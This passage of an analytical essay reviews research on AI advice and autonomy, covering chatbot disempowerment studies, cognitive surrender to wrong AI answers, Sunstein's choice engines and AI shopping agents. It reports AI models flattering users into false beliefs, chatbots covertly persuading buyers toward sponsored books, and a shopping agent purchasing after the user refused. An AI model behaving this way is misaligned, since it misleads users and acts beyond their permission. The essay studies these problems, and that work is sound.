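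The most common route to reality distortion was flattery, in which Claude enthusiastically confirmed what the user already believed. These findings only partly fit the argument about error, which is usually made against systems that steer people away from their own odd choices and towards the sensible one. These users kept their own mistaken judgment and didn't hear the disagreement that might have corrected it. Someone who suspects her colleagues of a conspiracy, for example, needs an adviser who will disagree with her.

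Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 chatbot conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, and this was true of all three forms. Companies train chatbots partly on human preferences, so training may gradually favour advice that people like in the moment over advice that would serve them better.

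The researchers tested this with a preference model, a program used in training to predict which reply people would prefer. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to bring out the problem, then used the preference model to select among them. The frequency of disempowering replies changed little with selection. That is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but it also means ordinary preference training is unlikely to fix the problem by itself.

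### Why potential is not harm, and why the increase is hard to explain

An interaction can rate high in potential for disempowerment and still turn out well. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a visit to the doctor, who controls the patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about the illness. This creates potential for disempowerment, but none occurs if the doctor serves the patient's interests as the patient sees them. Similarly, a man who finds it hard to write to his estranged brother may ask Claude for the whole letter, recognise it as what he has wanted to say for years, and send it unchanged. If he did this often enough, his use of Claude would also be rated high in potential.

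Some conversations showed actual harm. People sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and expressed regret. To protect privacy, the study gives illustrative paraphrases of their remarks, such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Both come close to the definition of a lost authentic choice. Conversations with signs of such regret had fewer thumbs-ups than average. But approval stayed above average where people had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it, presumably because they still held the belief.

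The number of confirmed cases is probably too low, since most people who regret a message won't return to the chatbot to say so. The estimates of potential could be wrong in either direction. When Sharma and colleagues compared their ratings with human ratings, more than 95% were within one level. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater who always confused moderate with severe would pass it. The rates seem trustworthy only to within an order of magnitude.

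Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. New models alone should have produced a sudden jump, but the increase took several months. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of it, because the rates also rose within those topics. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started using it.

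The increase could also come from a change in which conversations people choose to rate. Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations after a limited time, so the researchers had to use rated ones. Suppose that out of 1,000 rated conversations, 30 have disempowerment potential and 400 are complaints about simple failures, such as code that doesn't run. If a better model reduces those complaints to 100, only 700 rated conversations remain, and the share with disempowerment potential rises from 3% to 4.3% even though nobody is using the chatbot differently. Sharma and colleagues can't separate these explanations and don't attribute the rise to any one of them.

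### How often people accept wrong answers

Neither the British trial nor the Claude study could show whether users had thought about the advice before accepting it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tried to test this with puzzles that have a known answer. They distinguish cognitive offloading, in which a person uses a tool but keeps reasoning, from cognitive surrender, in which the person adopts the AI's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny.

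Three experiments used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this type, a notebook and a pencil cost £2.20 together, the notebook costs £2 more than the pencil, and the task is to find the price of the pencil. Many people answer 20p, but the correct answer is 10p. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to a random selection of the puzzles and confidently explain the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

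In the first experiment, with 359 people in a university laboratory, participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles. They followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Across all three experiments, participants adopted 73.2% of the wrong answers they received. They rejected another 19.7% and solved the puzzle, and rejected the rest but still got the puzzle wrong.

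Those figures make people look more credulous than they were. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give unaided, and participants without AI got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, so some of those who "followed" the chatbot would have made the same mistake alone. The drop in accuracy is a better guide. Accuracy fell 14.3 points, from 45.8% without AI to 31.5% on puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong, and people consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of those puzzles. If the whole drop came from the consultations, about 27% of them turned a right answer into a wrong one (14.3 ÷ 52.8). That is still a large share, but it is about a third of the headline rate.

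On puzzles where the chatbot was set to give the right answer, accuracy rose to 71%. Average accuracy across the two kinds of puzzle was about 51%, so people did better with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than with none. If people kept using it in the same way, it would improve their results as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Current chatbots are right far more often than that on puzzles like these. So for questions with a correct answer, even fairly uncritical reliance can leave people with fewer errors, as the critics argue at step 4.

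People who used the chatbot were worse at judging how well they were doing. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it, and confidence did not fall noticeably among people who had been given more wrong answers. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad has no reason to check other sources when it matters.

Shaw and Nave also tested what would change this. A 30-second limit per puzzle lowered accuracy overall but made little difference to how often people followed wrong advice. Money and feedback together had a larger effect. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20% among people without these incentives. They also followed correct advice slightly more often,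 so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. People who scored higher on a reasoning test tended to resist wrong answers better, while those who trusted AI more were easier to mislead.

Because Shaw and Nave combined the payment with the feedback, it's impossible to say which helped. If it was mainly the feedback, the remedy will be hard to apply to personal decisions, because the result of ending a relationship, for example, may take years to become clear, if it ever does. It would be easier to warn people when a chatbot is unsure. The experiments also measured only single sessions, so they don't show whether people later give up sooner on their own, as Liu and colleagues found with fractions.

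### Major decisions by coin toss

To judge whether advice improves people's lives, it helps to know how their decisions turn out without it. Comparing people who quit their jobs with people who stay doesn't show the effect of quitting, because the two groups differ in many other ways. Levitt (*Heads or Tails*, 2020) avoided this problem by persuading thousands of people to let chance influence their decisions.

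In January 2013 Levitt, an economist at the University of Chicago, opened a website for people struggling to make a decision. Visitors chose a question, such as whether to quit their job, and tossed a virtual coin. In most cases heads meant making the change and tails meant leaving things as they were, for at least two months. Levitt surveyed them two and six months later and, where possible, surveyed a friend or relative. Over about a year, the site recorded 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about breaking up with a partner.

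The coin had some influence even on important decisions. Two months later, 56% of people had done what it indicated, but half would have done so if everyone had ignored it. People who got heads were about 11 percentage points more likely to have made the change than those who got tails, so the coin swayed only about one person in nine. Similarly, some of the three-quarters of people who "followed" the advice in the chatbot trial may have done the same without it.

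Levitt then compared the happiness of everyone who got heads with that of everyone who got tails, whatever they then did. Because chance had sorted them, the two groups should have started out alike. For important decisions, the difference after six months works out at about 0.24 points on a ten-point scale. Only about 11% of people had acted differently because of the coin. If the coin affected happiness only through their decisions, those people must account for the whole difference, and they gained on average 0.24 ÷ 0.112, or about 2.15 points. With a standard error of 0.65, the true gain could plausibly be from 0.9 to 3.4 points. There was no clear effect on happiness after two months, or for minor decisions such as dyeing one's hair.

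Someone who is truly torn between two options should, on average, do equally well with either. Levitt's participants did better when they made the change, which suggests that people are too cautious when facing major decisions. Like the London commuters before the strike, they had stuck with what they knew for too long.

The calculation divides by 0.112, which multiplies any bias by about nine. If people who got heads exaggerated their happiness by a tenth of a point, the estimated gain would rise by about 0.9 points. The estimate for quitting a job is 5.2 points, more than half the scale, which is too large to take literally. Levitt also received only 8,159 completed surveys at six months. He checked whether differences in who replied could have distorted the results, and thought it unlikely that the happiness estimate was strongly biased.

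Most of Levitt's participants had heard about the site through Freakonomics, his popular brand of books and podcasts, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. All of them were finding a decision difficult and were at least curious about settling it with a coin, so we can't infer anything from the result about contented employees or happy couples. Perhaps the participants were also unusually bad at making changes and had waited far too long. Levitt replies that in that case their happiness should have risen within two months, but someone who has just left a job or a partner may need longer than that to feel the benefit.

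Despite these doubts, the study is some of the best evidence on how personal choices turn out when no system has recommended them. It supports step 3 to a degree. Many of these changes must have looked no better than the status quo to the people considering them. A careful adviser with the same information might have advised against them, and one that told everyone to wait until they were sure would have prevented a good deal of happiness.

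But a critic can use the same result to argue that people left to themselves erred systematically in one direction, and that an adviser could correct for this by telling anyone who was evenly torn to make the change. Designers of some consumer tools already try to correct biases in a similar way. Whether chatbots lean towards change or caution on personal questions is therefore worth measuring. Luettgau and colleagues graded the advice in their trial for its stakes and safety, but those grades don't show which way it leaned. A lean in either direction would also push millions of people the same way, whereas Levitt's coin told half of its users to make a change and half not to.

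The coin study also suggests that two to three weeks was too soon to judge the chatbot's advice. If people need six months to feel the benefit of a major change, the trial could have missed both good and bad effects of the few life-changing decisions among its many small ones.

### When deferring is one's own choice

Defenders of AI advice can accept nearly all these findings and still deny that anyone has lost autonomy. Handing over a choice can fit a person's own values, as it does for the gardener who gladly leaves the planning to an app. A woman might tell her doctor that she would give up two years of life to keep hiking, then take his advice without reading the research. Sharma and colleagues agree that deference is not disempowering in itself, citing adults who voluntarily enter relationships in which they cede authority. Shaw and Nave say that even cognitive surrender is "not inherently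 irrational" when the system's judgment is better than one's own. Some people may not want to choose. Levitt suggests that his participants let a coin decide partly because people feel less regret over a decision that wasn't theirs.

Accepting an answer without checking it can be a sound policy. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time, and spending ten minutes checking each answer catches half of its errors. Checking 100 answers then takes 1,000 minutes and catches 2.5 errors on average, or one every 400 minutes. That much checking isn't worthwhile for a puzzle worth 20 cents, but it is before an operation. So someone who accepts a wrong answer hasn't necessarily surrendered her judgment. She may have reasonably decided that checking answers to this kind of question wasn't worth her time.

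The reply is persuasive for people who defer in this way, but it doesn't show how many people do. Someone who defers by choice should check more when more depends on the answer, and should trust an adviser less after seeing it fail. Shaw and Nave's third experiment offers some encouragement, since people became much more selective once they had money at stake and could see the errors, but they still adopted most of the wrong answers. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues is less informative on this point, because it recorded whether people followed advice but not how hard they had thought about it first. Someone who follows a suggestion to change careers may have spent a week agonising over it.

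A person who defers by choice can stop. If researchers took the chatbot away for a month, she might find decisions slower and more tiresome, but she would still make them. The user who couldn't decide whether to shower or eat first probably would not manage as well, although people in a crisis often struggle with decisions even without a chatbot. To tell whether relying on the chatbot caused the difficulty, researchers would need to know how the same people coped before they began to rely on it.

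People's satisfaction with relying on a chatbot for advice is weak evidence that the advice is good for them, because the people in Sharma and colleagues' data who had acted on false beliefs were among the satisfied. Regret is decent evidence that something went wrong. A better test would be to ask people again once they know how the advice was produced, for instance that the chatbot tends to agree with whoever is asking.

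The most direct test would concern values. Researchers could ask people what matters to them at work, then, a few weeks later, have a chatbot advise them on two job offers. Half would get advice that fitted their answers, and half would get equally fluent advice that conflicted with them, for example by putting salary above the free time they had called essential. People who were using the chatbot as the hiker uses her doctor would object to the conflicting advice, or at least follow it much less often. If both groups followed the advice equally often, the most likely explanation would be that the chatbot was choosing for them, though the researchers would first have to rule out that people had changed their minds.

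## AI that corrects consumers' mistakes

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor and co-author of *Nudge*, proposes using software on a large scale to correct predictable errors, such as the excessive caution of Levitt's participants. His proposal is the best case against valuing error, because he would leave people free to choose and argues only that they would be better off making fewer mistakes.

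### How a choice engine would work

*Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) describes choice engines, software that takes information about a person and what she wants and returns a recommendation or a short list. In one of Sunstein's examples, a laptop buyer enters a limit of $1,200, a weight under three pounds and at least eight hours of battery life. An engine could recommend what similar buyers prefer, or a language model could advise her in conversation. Sunstein asked ChatGPT which large dog would suit a suburban house and thought the answer excellent. He could judge it because he already knew a lot about dogs, but most people who need such advice can't.

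An engine could rank options as Good, Better and Best, or mark one as "Best For You" and show the others on request. How paternalistic it is depends on what happens when the user wants something else. An engine that lists suitable pension plans does not interfere with anyone's choice. If an employee wants a plan with high fees, a moderately paternalistic engine might ask whether she is sure and make her click several times before she can pick it, while a highly paternalistic one would not let her pick it at all.

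Sunstein wants engines to be personal because measures aimed at everybody often reach the wrong people. Calorie labels and graphic warnings on sugary drinks both seem to affect people with good self-control more than people without it. People in one large sample would have paid about $1 on average to avoid seeing the graphic warnings. A label can therefore improve the average diet while making people worse off, if it changes the habits of those who had no problem and only makes those who do feel ashamed. An engine could in principle intervene only when a particular user is about to make a particular mistake.

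### Internalities and the price of a car

Of the mistakes consumers make, Sunstein is most concerned with internalities, the costs that a person's present choices impose on their future self. These come mainly from present bias, the habit of giving too much weight to what happens now. He calls the neglected future "Laterland", a country we aren't sure we will ever visit.

Suppose car A costs $1,000 less than car B but will use $1,500 more in fuel. A buyer who notices only half the fuel cost weighs the $1,000 saving against $750 in extra fuel, picks A, and ends up $500 worse off. An AI system that steers her to B prevents the loss.

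Now suppose A also has a quality worth $600 to her that the engine has no data on, such as a boot that holds her father's wheelchair unfolded. A is then worth $1,000 + $600 − $1,500 = $100 more to her than B. She was right to pick A, even though she overlooked half the fuel cost, and she would lose $100 if she followed the engine's advice and switched to B.

How much harm the engine does depends on how hard it pushes. The table shows how each buyer fares compared with simply buying B:

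| What the engine does | Buyer with no special reason to want A | Buyer with the wheelchair |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −$500 | +$100 |
| States the fuel cost, and she takes all of it into account | $0 | +$100 |
| Recommends B, and she complies | $0 | $0 |
| Puts $300 worth of time and annoyance in the way of buying A | $0 | −$200 |

Plain information gives the best result for both buyers. The case for firmer measures depends on people ignoring that information, and then at least one buyer loses out. Obstacles must cost more than $250 to deter the first buyer, because A looks $250 better to that buyer. If they cost $300, the second buyer, to whom A looks $850 better, is still free to choose A and does so, paying $300 for an actual advantage of $100.

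Even so, an engine that everybody obeyed would do more good than harm unless more than five-sixths of buyers had a reason like the wheelchair, because it would cost those buyers only $100 each and save the others $500 each. If the hidden quality were worth $1,500, the engine would cost those buyers $1,000 each, and the threshold would fall to one-third. A critic at step 4 can therefore admit that engines will override some good choices and still argue that they do more good than harm, as long as what they miss is usually small or rare.

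Researchers disagree about whether real buyers neglect fuel costs. Sunstein cites a study by Gillingham and colleagues in which car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs like 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price, which makes the buyer in the example unusually attentive. He also cites contrary evidence that buyers adjust their choice of car when petrol prices change, and that emphatic information about fuel economy did not lead people to choose different cars. The latter finding suggests that they had already taken fuel into account. But Gillingham and colleagues inferred neglect from buyers who barely responded when a carmaker's wrong mileage figures were corrected. A weak response to new information can therefore mean that buyers neglect fuel costs or that they have already considered them, depending on what they knew beforehand.

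The US Department of Transportation under President Obama estimated that its fuel economy standards would bring $633 billion in benefits over fifteen years, including $529 billion that drivers would save on fuel. If many people bought less fuel-efficient cars for good reasons, much of that sum is not a benefit. Sunstein concedes that the engineers behind such estimates may have missed some losses, as in the wheelchair example.

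### How much freedom Sunstein would keep

*Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) argues that choice engines can correct consumers' errors while preserving their autonomy and respecting their dignity. Because people care about different things, Sunstein insists on "a high degree of freedom of choice", even when people's choices harm their future selves. Someone who uses an engine to choose a car can always pick a different one from the one it suggests, and personalisation makes it less likely that she will need to.

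Sunstein, though, treats this freedom as a presumption that evidence can defeat. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Sunstein, 2020), he says regulators should respect people's choices about their own lives if those choices are adequately informed and sufficiently free from bias. *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (Sunstein, 2026) sorts the wider dispute into three camps. Coercive paternalists favour mandates and bans. Libertarian paternalists favour nudges, such as warnings and automatic enrolment, which steer people but leave every option open. Antipaternalists would at most help people to choose more competently. Sunstein thinks each camp is right under some conditions. The case for coercion is stronger when nearly everyone errs, nudges work well when people differ, and leaving people alone makes sense when they differ and are also informed and unbiased. He finds the case for compulsory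 fuel economy standards at least plausible.

He warns that an engine might know too little about its users, have biases of its own, or serve a designer who wants the users' money. When he asked ChatGPT for a guide to manipulating people into buying an expensive car, it gave him ten techniques, with some remarks about ethics before and after them. He wants the law to restrict hidden fees, as well as options that are plainly worse than another on the same list. Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026) add in *Algorithmic Harm* that the personalisation that helps consumers can also harm them, especially the unsophisticated.

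An engine may also count harm to other people, which is different from correcting the buyer's mistakes. For example, it could add the social cost of carbon emissions to a car's price. Sunstein suggests that an engine could show its rankings with and without such costs, which seems to be the minimum that honesty requires.

### Mill's two reasons for leaving people alone

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains two different arguments for letting people run their own lives, and better prediction affects them very differently.

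The first argument is that a person knows her own circumstances best, having what Mill calls "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing those that can be possessed by anyone else". Outsiders have to rely on general rules, which may be wrong or may not fit the case. AI clearly weakens this argument, but more for some kinds of knowledge than for others. An AI system can have more information than the buyer about fuel consumption and about how often people like her regret a purchase. It has less information about her father's wheelchair until she mentions it. Some things about her future may be impossible for either to predict.

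The second argument is about character. Mill thought that perception and judgment, like muscles, are "improved only by being used", and that people use them only when they make a choice. He granted that someone might be kept out of harm's way without using any of them, but asked what such a person would be worth as a human being. His argument therefore already covers the perfect engine, and more accurate prediction doesn't answer it. Greater accuracy may even make the problem worse, because a better engine gives people less reason to think for themselves.

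Neither argument rules out advice. Mill allowed people to offer it, and even to press it on someone who hadn't asked, as long as that person made the final decision. He also thought an official could seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man did not want to fall into the river. But if harm was only a risk and not a certainty, the official should warn him and let him cross. Most of what Sunstein proposes is like the warning. The obstacles and mandates are more like seizing the man, although buying a car with high fuel bills is hardly comparable to stepping onto an unsafe bridge.

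*Brave New Nudge*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships and funds prototypes for technologists who want to build AI for human flourishing, uses the argument about character to reply to Sunstein. It quotes him as saying that the words of *On Liberty* are about knowledge "but the music is romantic", and objects that he then addresses only the argument about knowledge. It argues that the more an engine outperforms a person's own judgment, the more sensible it is for her to defer. The more she defers, the less she practises, and the wider the gap becomes. After ten years she can still opt out, but she no longer has the judgment that would make opting out worthwhile. A dishonest engine could then exploit the trust she learned from an honest one.

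Each step in that argument is an empirical claim, and the first is much better supported than the rest. As evidence of lost capacity, the essay cites a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which mathematics students' exam scores were 17% lower after they had practised with AI. But someone who buys a car every eight years gets little practice at it anyway, and seldom finds out how the other car would have turned out. The argument becomes serious only if engines cover most of a person's choices, including the frequent ones she learns from.

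Sunstein's most effective answer is that the argument from character can itself be paternalistic. In *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic* (Sunstein, 2017), he points out that people often do not want to choose, so forcing them to choose overrides their wishes. A designer who withholds a recommendation from a tired nurse because deliberating would improve her character is interfering with her for her own good. (Experiments have found that other people will pay to keep a decision for themselves.) Sunstein's answer defeats the case for compulsory choosing, but it is weaker against a designer who offers an engine that explains its reasoning and lets users decide how much of it to read.

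The essay's second objection is harder to answer. Sunstein's engines steer people towards what they would choose if they were informed and unbiased, so somebody has to decide what counts as a bias. The car buyer who gives less weight to next year's fuel costs may be making a mistake, or she may just care more about this year. Sunstein acknowledges that calling a choice present-biased assumes that a person now and the same person in ten years are one self, whose welfare should be added up. He accepts that assumption, as most people probably would. But building it into an engine settles a question about what matters in the buyer's life, and if her tastes adapt to the engine's recommendations, her later satisfaction won't show whether the answer was right.

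Some philosophers instead think paternalism is wrong because it insults adults by treating their judgment as inferior. On this view, an engine that the buyer chose to consult insults nobody. If her employer or government imposes it, personalization could make the insult worse, because the engine puts obstacles only in front of people it has classed as weak-willed. None of these views requires paternalism to be wrong in every case, and Parry's *Why paternalism is wrong (when it is wrong)* (2026) includes that qualification in its title. In lectures at Yale in 2012, Sunstein complained that objections to paternalism were "unhelpfully abstract" and depended on empirical assumptions that might not hold. That criticism is fair, but it applies equally to claims about paternalism's benefits.

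### Nudging at the scale of AI

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), the philosopher Philipp Koralus is more concerned with how millions of AI recommendations affect a society's ability to learn than with how a single one affects an individual.

Koralus starts with Sunstein's claim that nudges are inevitable because every choice has to be presented in some form. A pension form must enrol people by default, leave them out by default, or make them answer, so it is pointless to wish nudges away. Koralus replies that rewording most choices isn't enough to change what people choose, and that reliable effects are hard to find. Some researchers have argued that no evidence for nudging remains after correcting for the tendency to publish only positive results. He adds that many old cities grew without a planner, and that it wouldn't be useful to call their street layouts "urban planning".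 Similarly, a default that nobody designed is different from one that a government chose in order to change behaviour.

This objection works against the general claim but less well against choice engines, because anyone who asks for a recommendation gets a ranking, and some option has to come first. The evidence that nudges are weak suggests that they do little to correct mistakes, but also that they do little to threaten autonomy. Koralus's argument depends on AI being much more persuasive than a form with a pre-ticked box, and in some experiments it has been.

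Koralus's main argument is that nudges can make people less able to adapt. Markets and science correct themselves because many people try things, see what happens and adjust. A nudge depends on a model of how the world works, and the more that model shapes people's decisions, the less they learn from the world directly. Koralus uses the example of default pensions invested in index funds, which hold shares across a whole market. These may be the right choice today, but if conditions change, for instance because most of the gains from AI go to privately owned companies, people who have never thought about their pension will be poorly prepared to respond. He would therefore judge any default by how it affects people's ability to adapt, as well as by whether it is correct.

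The London commuters don't fully fit this account, because they seldom experimented when left alone. Koralus's argument is stronger where one engine, built on one model, advises a whole country.

He also argues that personalisation conflicts with openness. If a government puts a warning on every bottle of lemonade, people can compare notes and complain. If each person sees different warnings, they have no shared experience to complain about. In the extreme case, they share only a notice that their AI may contain nudges in the public interest. This is a serious objection because Sunstein himself says that officials owe citizens transparency. A regulator could restore some openness by running thousands of invented customers through an engine and publishing the results.

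The engine might also act for someone other than its user. Koralus doubts that anyone would buy software that shows them gruesome pictures whenever they want a fizzy drink, so he concludes that many personalised nudges make sense only under central control. But people do buy tools to restrain themselves, such as apps that block distracting websites, and they would probably buy one that pointed out fuel costs. His doubt therefore applies to the more heavy-handed interventions in Sunstein's range.

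Koralus would rather have AI that asks good questions, as Socrates did, and leaves the judgment to the user. A car buyer who was asked what she carries would remember that she needs room for a wheelchair, which the recommendation engine had not taken into account. But answering questions takes time, and some buyers just want to know which car to get.

### Choices that change the chooser

Sunstein lists romantic partners among the things a choice engine might help people find. Such a choice can change what a person wants, which creates a difficulty that choosing a car does not.

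Philosophers call an experience transformative if people can't know what it is like until they have it and it changes their core values. Becoming a parent is the usual example. Suppose Adam now rates a life without children at 7 out of 10 and a life with them at 5. If he has children, he will rate life with them at 9 and life without them at 3. Even perfect predictions of all four ratings wouldn't settle whether an engine should advise him by his current ratings or by the ones he would have as a parent.

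Farbod Akhlaghi argued in 2023 that people have a moral right to "revelatory autonomy", the right to discover by their own choice how a transformative decision, such as becoming a parent, will shape their lives and who they will become. Others have a matching duty not to interfere. In his example, Adam is deciding whether to have children. Akhlaghi rejected the idea that Adam's sister Charlie may step in whenever parenthood would be bad for Adam or would fail to maximise his expected utility, because she can't know what it will be like for him, and his preferences will change if he goes ahead. Akhlaghi counts rational persuasion as interference, along with force and manipulation. On this view, an AI system that argued Adam out of having children would need a justification strong enough to outweigh his right, even if everything it said was true.

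In *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* (2025), Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald reject the right. They argue that Akhlaghi's account faces the same problem of knowledge as the answers he dismisses. If nobody can tell beforehand what an experience will be like, it is also hard to tell when the reasons for interfering outweigh the right. They also argue that the right includes transformative choices to which no such right could apply, and that its rationale would extend to many choices that are unlikely to transform anyone. For instance, joining a violent cult would change a woman's values completely, but few people would say that her brother must not try to talk her out of it. A woman deciding whether to move back to the town where she grew up knows roughly what awaits her, but she seems to deserve much the same restraint from others as Adam.

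Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald do think Akhlaghi noticed something important, that people interfere in one another's transformative choices with far less justification than they suppose. This modest claim seems right, and it applies to software as much as to people. Prediction can still be useful, however. In Levitt's coin-toss study, people who made a major change were happier on average, and a person facing such a change can reasonably want to know that. But the average doesn't determine which of her possible selves should judge the outcome.

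Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, borrows a distinction between opting, in which a person faces a life-changing decision as her own, and drifting, in which she enters a new life through inertia. Ji worries that a ranked list of careers with a probability beside each can make drifting look like opting, because it presents an open question as an ordinary calculation. One of Ji's examples is a student who takes up computer science because AI has made it look valuable, even though AI is also removing entry-level jobs in the field. A human careers adviser could have made the same mistake, so the example shows more about how hard it is to predict the future than about any fault in AI. Ji's first remedy, that a system advising on such decisions should admit the limits of its predictions, is still sensible.

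### What field and laboratory tests have measured

A full test of a choice engine would count both the errors it corrected and the sound preferences it overrode. Researchers have mostly measured only one of these. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) notes that none of three earlier studies of AI shopping agents equates the product a model selects with the benefit to the person.

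A field trial with older Americans comes closest. In *How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?* (2019), Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale studied people in California who were choosing prescription drug insurance under Medicare, the public health programme for people over 65. They could choose from 22 plans, with an average premium of $66 a month. The researchers' online tool matched people's medical records with the plans (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2019). One randomly chosen group saw personalised information about each plan, a second also saw an algorithm's expert score for each plan, and a control group saw neither.

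According to Stanford's summary of the research, the tool led people to switch plans more, save more and feel more satisfied with the process, and these effects were larger with the expert score. People also spent more time choosing, the opposite of what the Cosmos Institute's argument would predict, at least for a single decision.

Bundorf and colleagues reason that if people had merely been wrong about what the plans offered, the personalised information would have corrected them and adding the score would have made no difference. The two groups did differ, so they conclude that the score also changed how people valued the plans' features. In the car example, this is like caring less about the wheelchair, as well as learning about the $1,500 of fuel. A score also spares people some arithmetic, so part of the extra response may be ordinary learning. Bundorf and colleagues warn that simple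 algorithmic advice moves everyone towards one set of "expert" preferences, while an engine that learns from what similar customers chose will reproduce those customers' mistakes.

They estimate that about a quarter of consumers in this market were missing out on substantial gains because of mistaken beliefs. But the trial can't show how many people who switched gave up something they would have valued, such as a convenient pharmacy or good customer service.

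It also exposed a weakness in making engines voluntary. The people the advice would have influenced most were the least likely to sign up, and those who used the tool were already keen shoppers. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) describes a similar pattern in simulations, where people accumulated more wealth when the prompts came from those who knew more about finance or had used AI before. Sunstein complains that calorie labels help those who need help least, and the same may be true of his remedy.

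People often follow AI advice even when its quality is uncertain. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 South Korean employees chose a hypothetical pension portfolio, saw an aggressive or conservative AI recommendation, and could then revise their choice. 81% revised it, and 95% of those who did moved towards the advice, though usually only part of the way. Two leading models had given substantively different recommendations from identical information, so at least some participants were moving towards a portfolio that another leading model would not have recommended.

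### Who the engine works for

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested what happens when an engine serves a seller. In the study, 2,012 frequent e-book readers picked an e-book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot run by one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

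| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting which books were promoted |
|---|---|---|
| High in the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

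Everyone was still free to pick any other book, so keeping every option available does little to protect people from a persuasive adviser. The labels that regulators usually require did not reliably help either. The same persuasive power could benefit a buyer if the AI were used to save her $500 on fuel.

It is less clear whether the readers were worse off. They could exchange their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between the versions. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points in the versions with persuasion. Perhaps most readers would have been equally happy with many of the books, or perhaps the chatbot had changed what they wanted. A choice between an unread book and a dollar is too crude a measure to distinguish these explanations.

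AI doesn't always persuade people on that scale. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person, or had no discussion. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, and also more sycophantic, but donations did not differ between the groups.

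Shopping agents can buy products as well as recommend them. *ShopSimulator* (2026) examined the failures of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, in a simulated shop. Nearly 80% of its errors at the point of purchase involved buying without confirming the details or after the user had explicitly said no. Newer models may be more careful, but *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) found that models often commit to a purchase when people would have wanted to be asked first. A simple check on whether the agent had enough evidence to go ahead reduced the problem, with far fewer interruptions than asking every time.

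Delegating choices to AI agents may also make those choices less distinctive and less varied. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) found this when comparing people's own choices with those that agents made for them. Personalising the agents partly offset the effect, and in one comparison personalised agents picked less popular options than the participants had picked for themselves. Those picks could be welcome exploration or a misreading of what the participants liked, and a measure of distinctiveness can't distinguish between the two.

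Telling the engine about the wheelchair helps a buyer only if the engine can weigh that need against money. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) tested how much money it took for language models to accept an inconvenience on a user's behalf. The models sometimes accepted discomfort for a small reward and sometimes refused money that involved no inconvenience. An engine that weighs money against comfort this unreliably might value the wheelchair space at $60 or $6,000.

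Telling the engine can also cost the buyer money. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) gave an AI buyer a description of its customer and let it talk to a seller. The AI buyer never stated a figure, but the seller's side could infer almost exactly how much the customer was willing to pay from the conversation alone. Alavi and Nozari argue that instructions to the agent can't prevent this, because the leak comes from delegation itself. If the car dealer works out that the wheelchair makes A worth $100 more than B to this buyer, he can add $99 to the price of A, and she will still buy it.

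## Experiments on what people give up to decide for themselves

It is hard to weigh what a gardener gains by planting tomatoes, simply because it is her garden, against the beans she loses. But if she values deciding for herself, she should be willing to give up some beans to do it. Economists have tried to measure this amount, which they call a control premium. It is the expected earnings a person gives up to keep control over a decision or an outcome.

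People also have ordinary reasons to keep a decision. An investor who turns down a fund manager may think she picks shares better than he does, or suspect him of putting his own interests first. An experiment has to remove such reasons to test whether people still want to decide for themselves.

### The price of a decision right

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) paired participants, one as principal and one as agent. Each pair had a project that could succeed or fail. Whoever held the decision right chose between two versions of the project, one better for the principal and one better for the agent, and decided how much effort to put in. More effort raised the chance of success, but the person deciding had to pay for it.

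The principal started with the right to decide. She wrote down what she would do if she kept it, and she set a minimum effort that the agent had to reach before she would hand it over. The agent chose his effort without seeing this minimum. If he reached it, his decision counted, and otherwise hers did. She couldn't influence his effort by overstating her minimum, so her best policy was to set it at exactly the effort where she no longer minded who decided.

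Later, the researchers turned the principal's two situations, keeping the decision and handing it over at that minimum, into lotteries with the same chances and the same payments to both players, but with nothing left for anyone to decide. The principal then stated the smallest sure sum she would take instead of each lottery.

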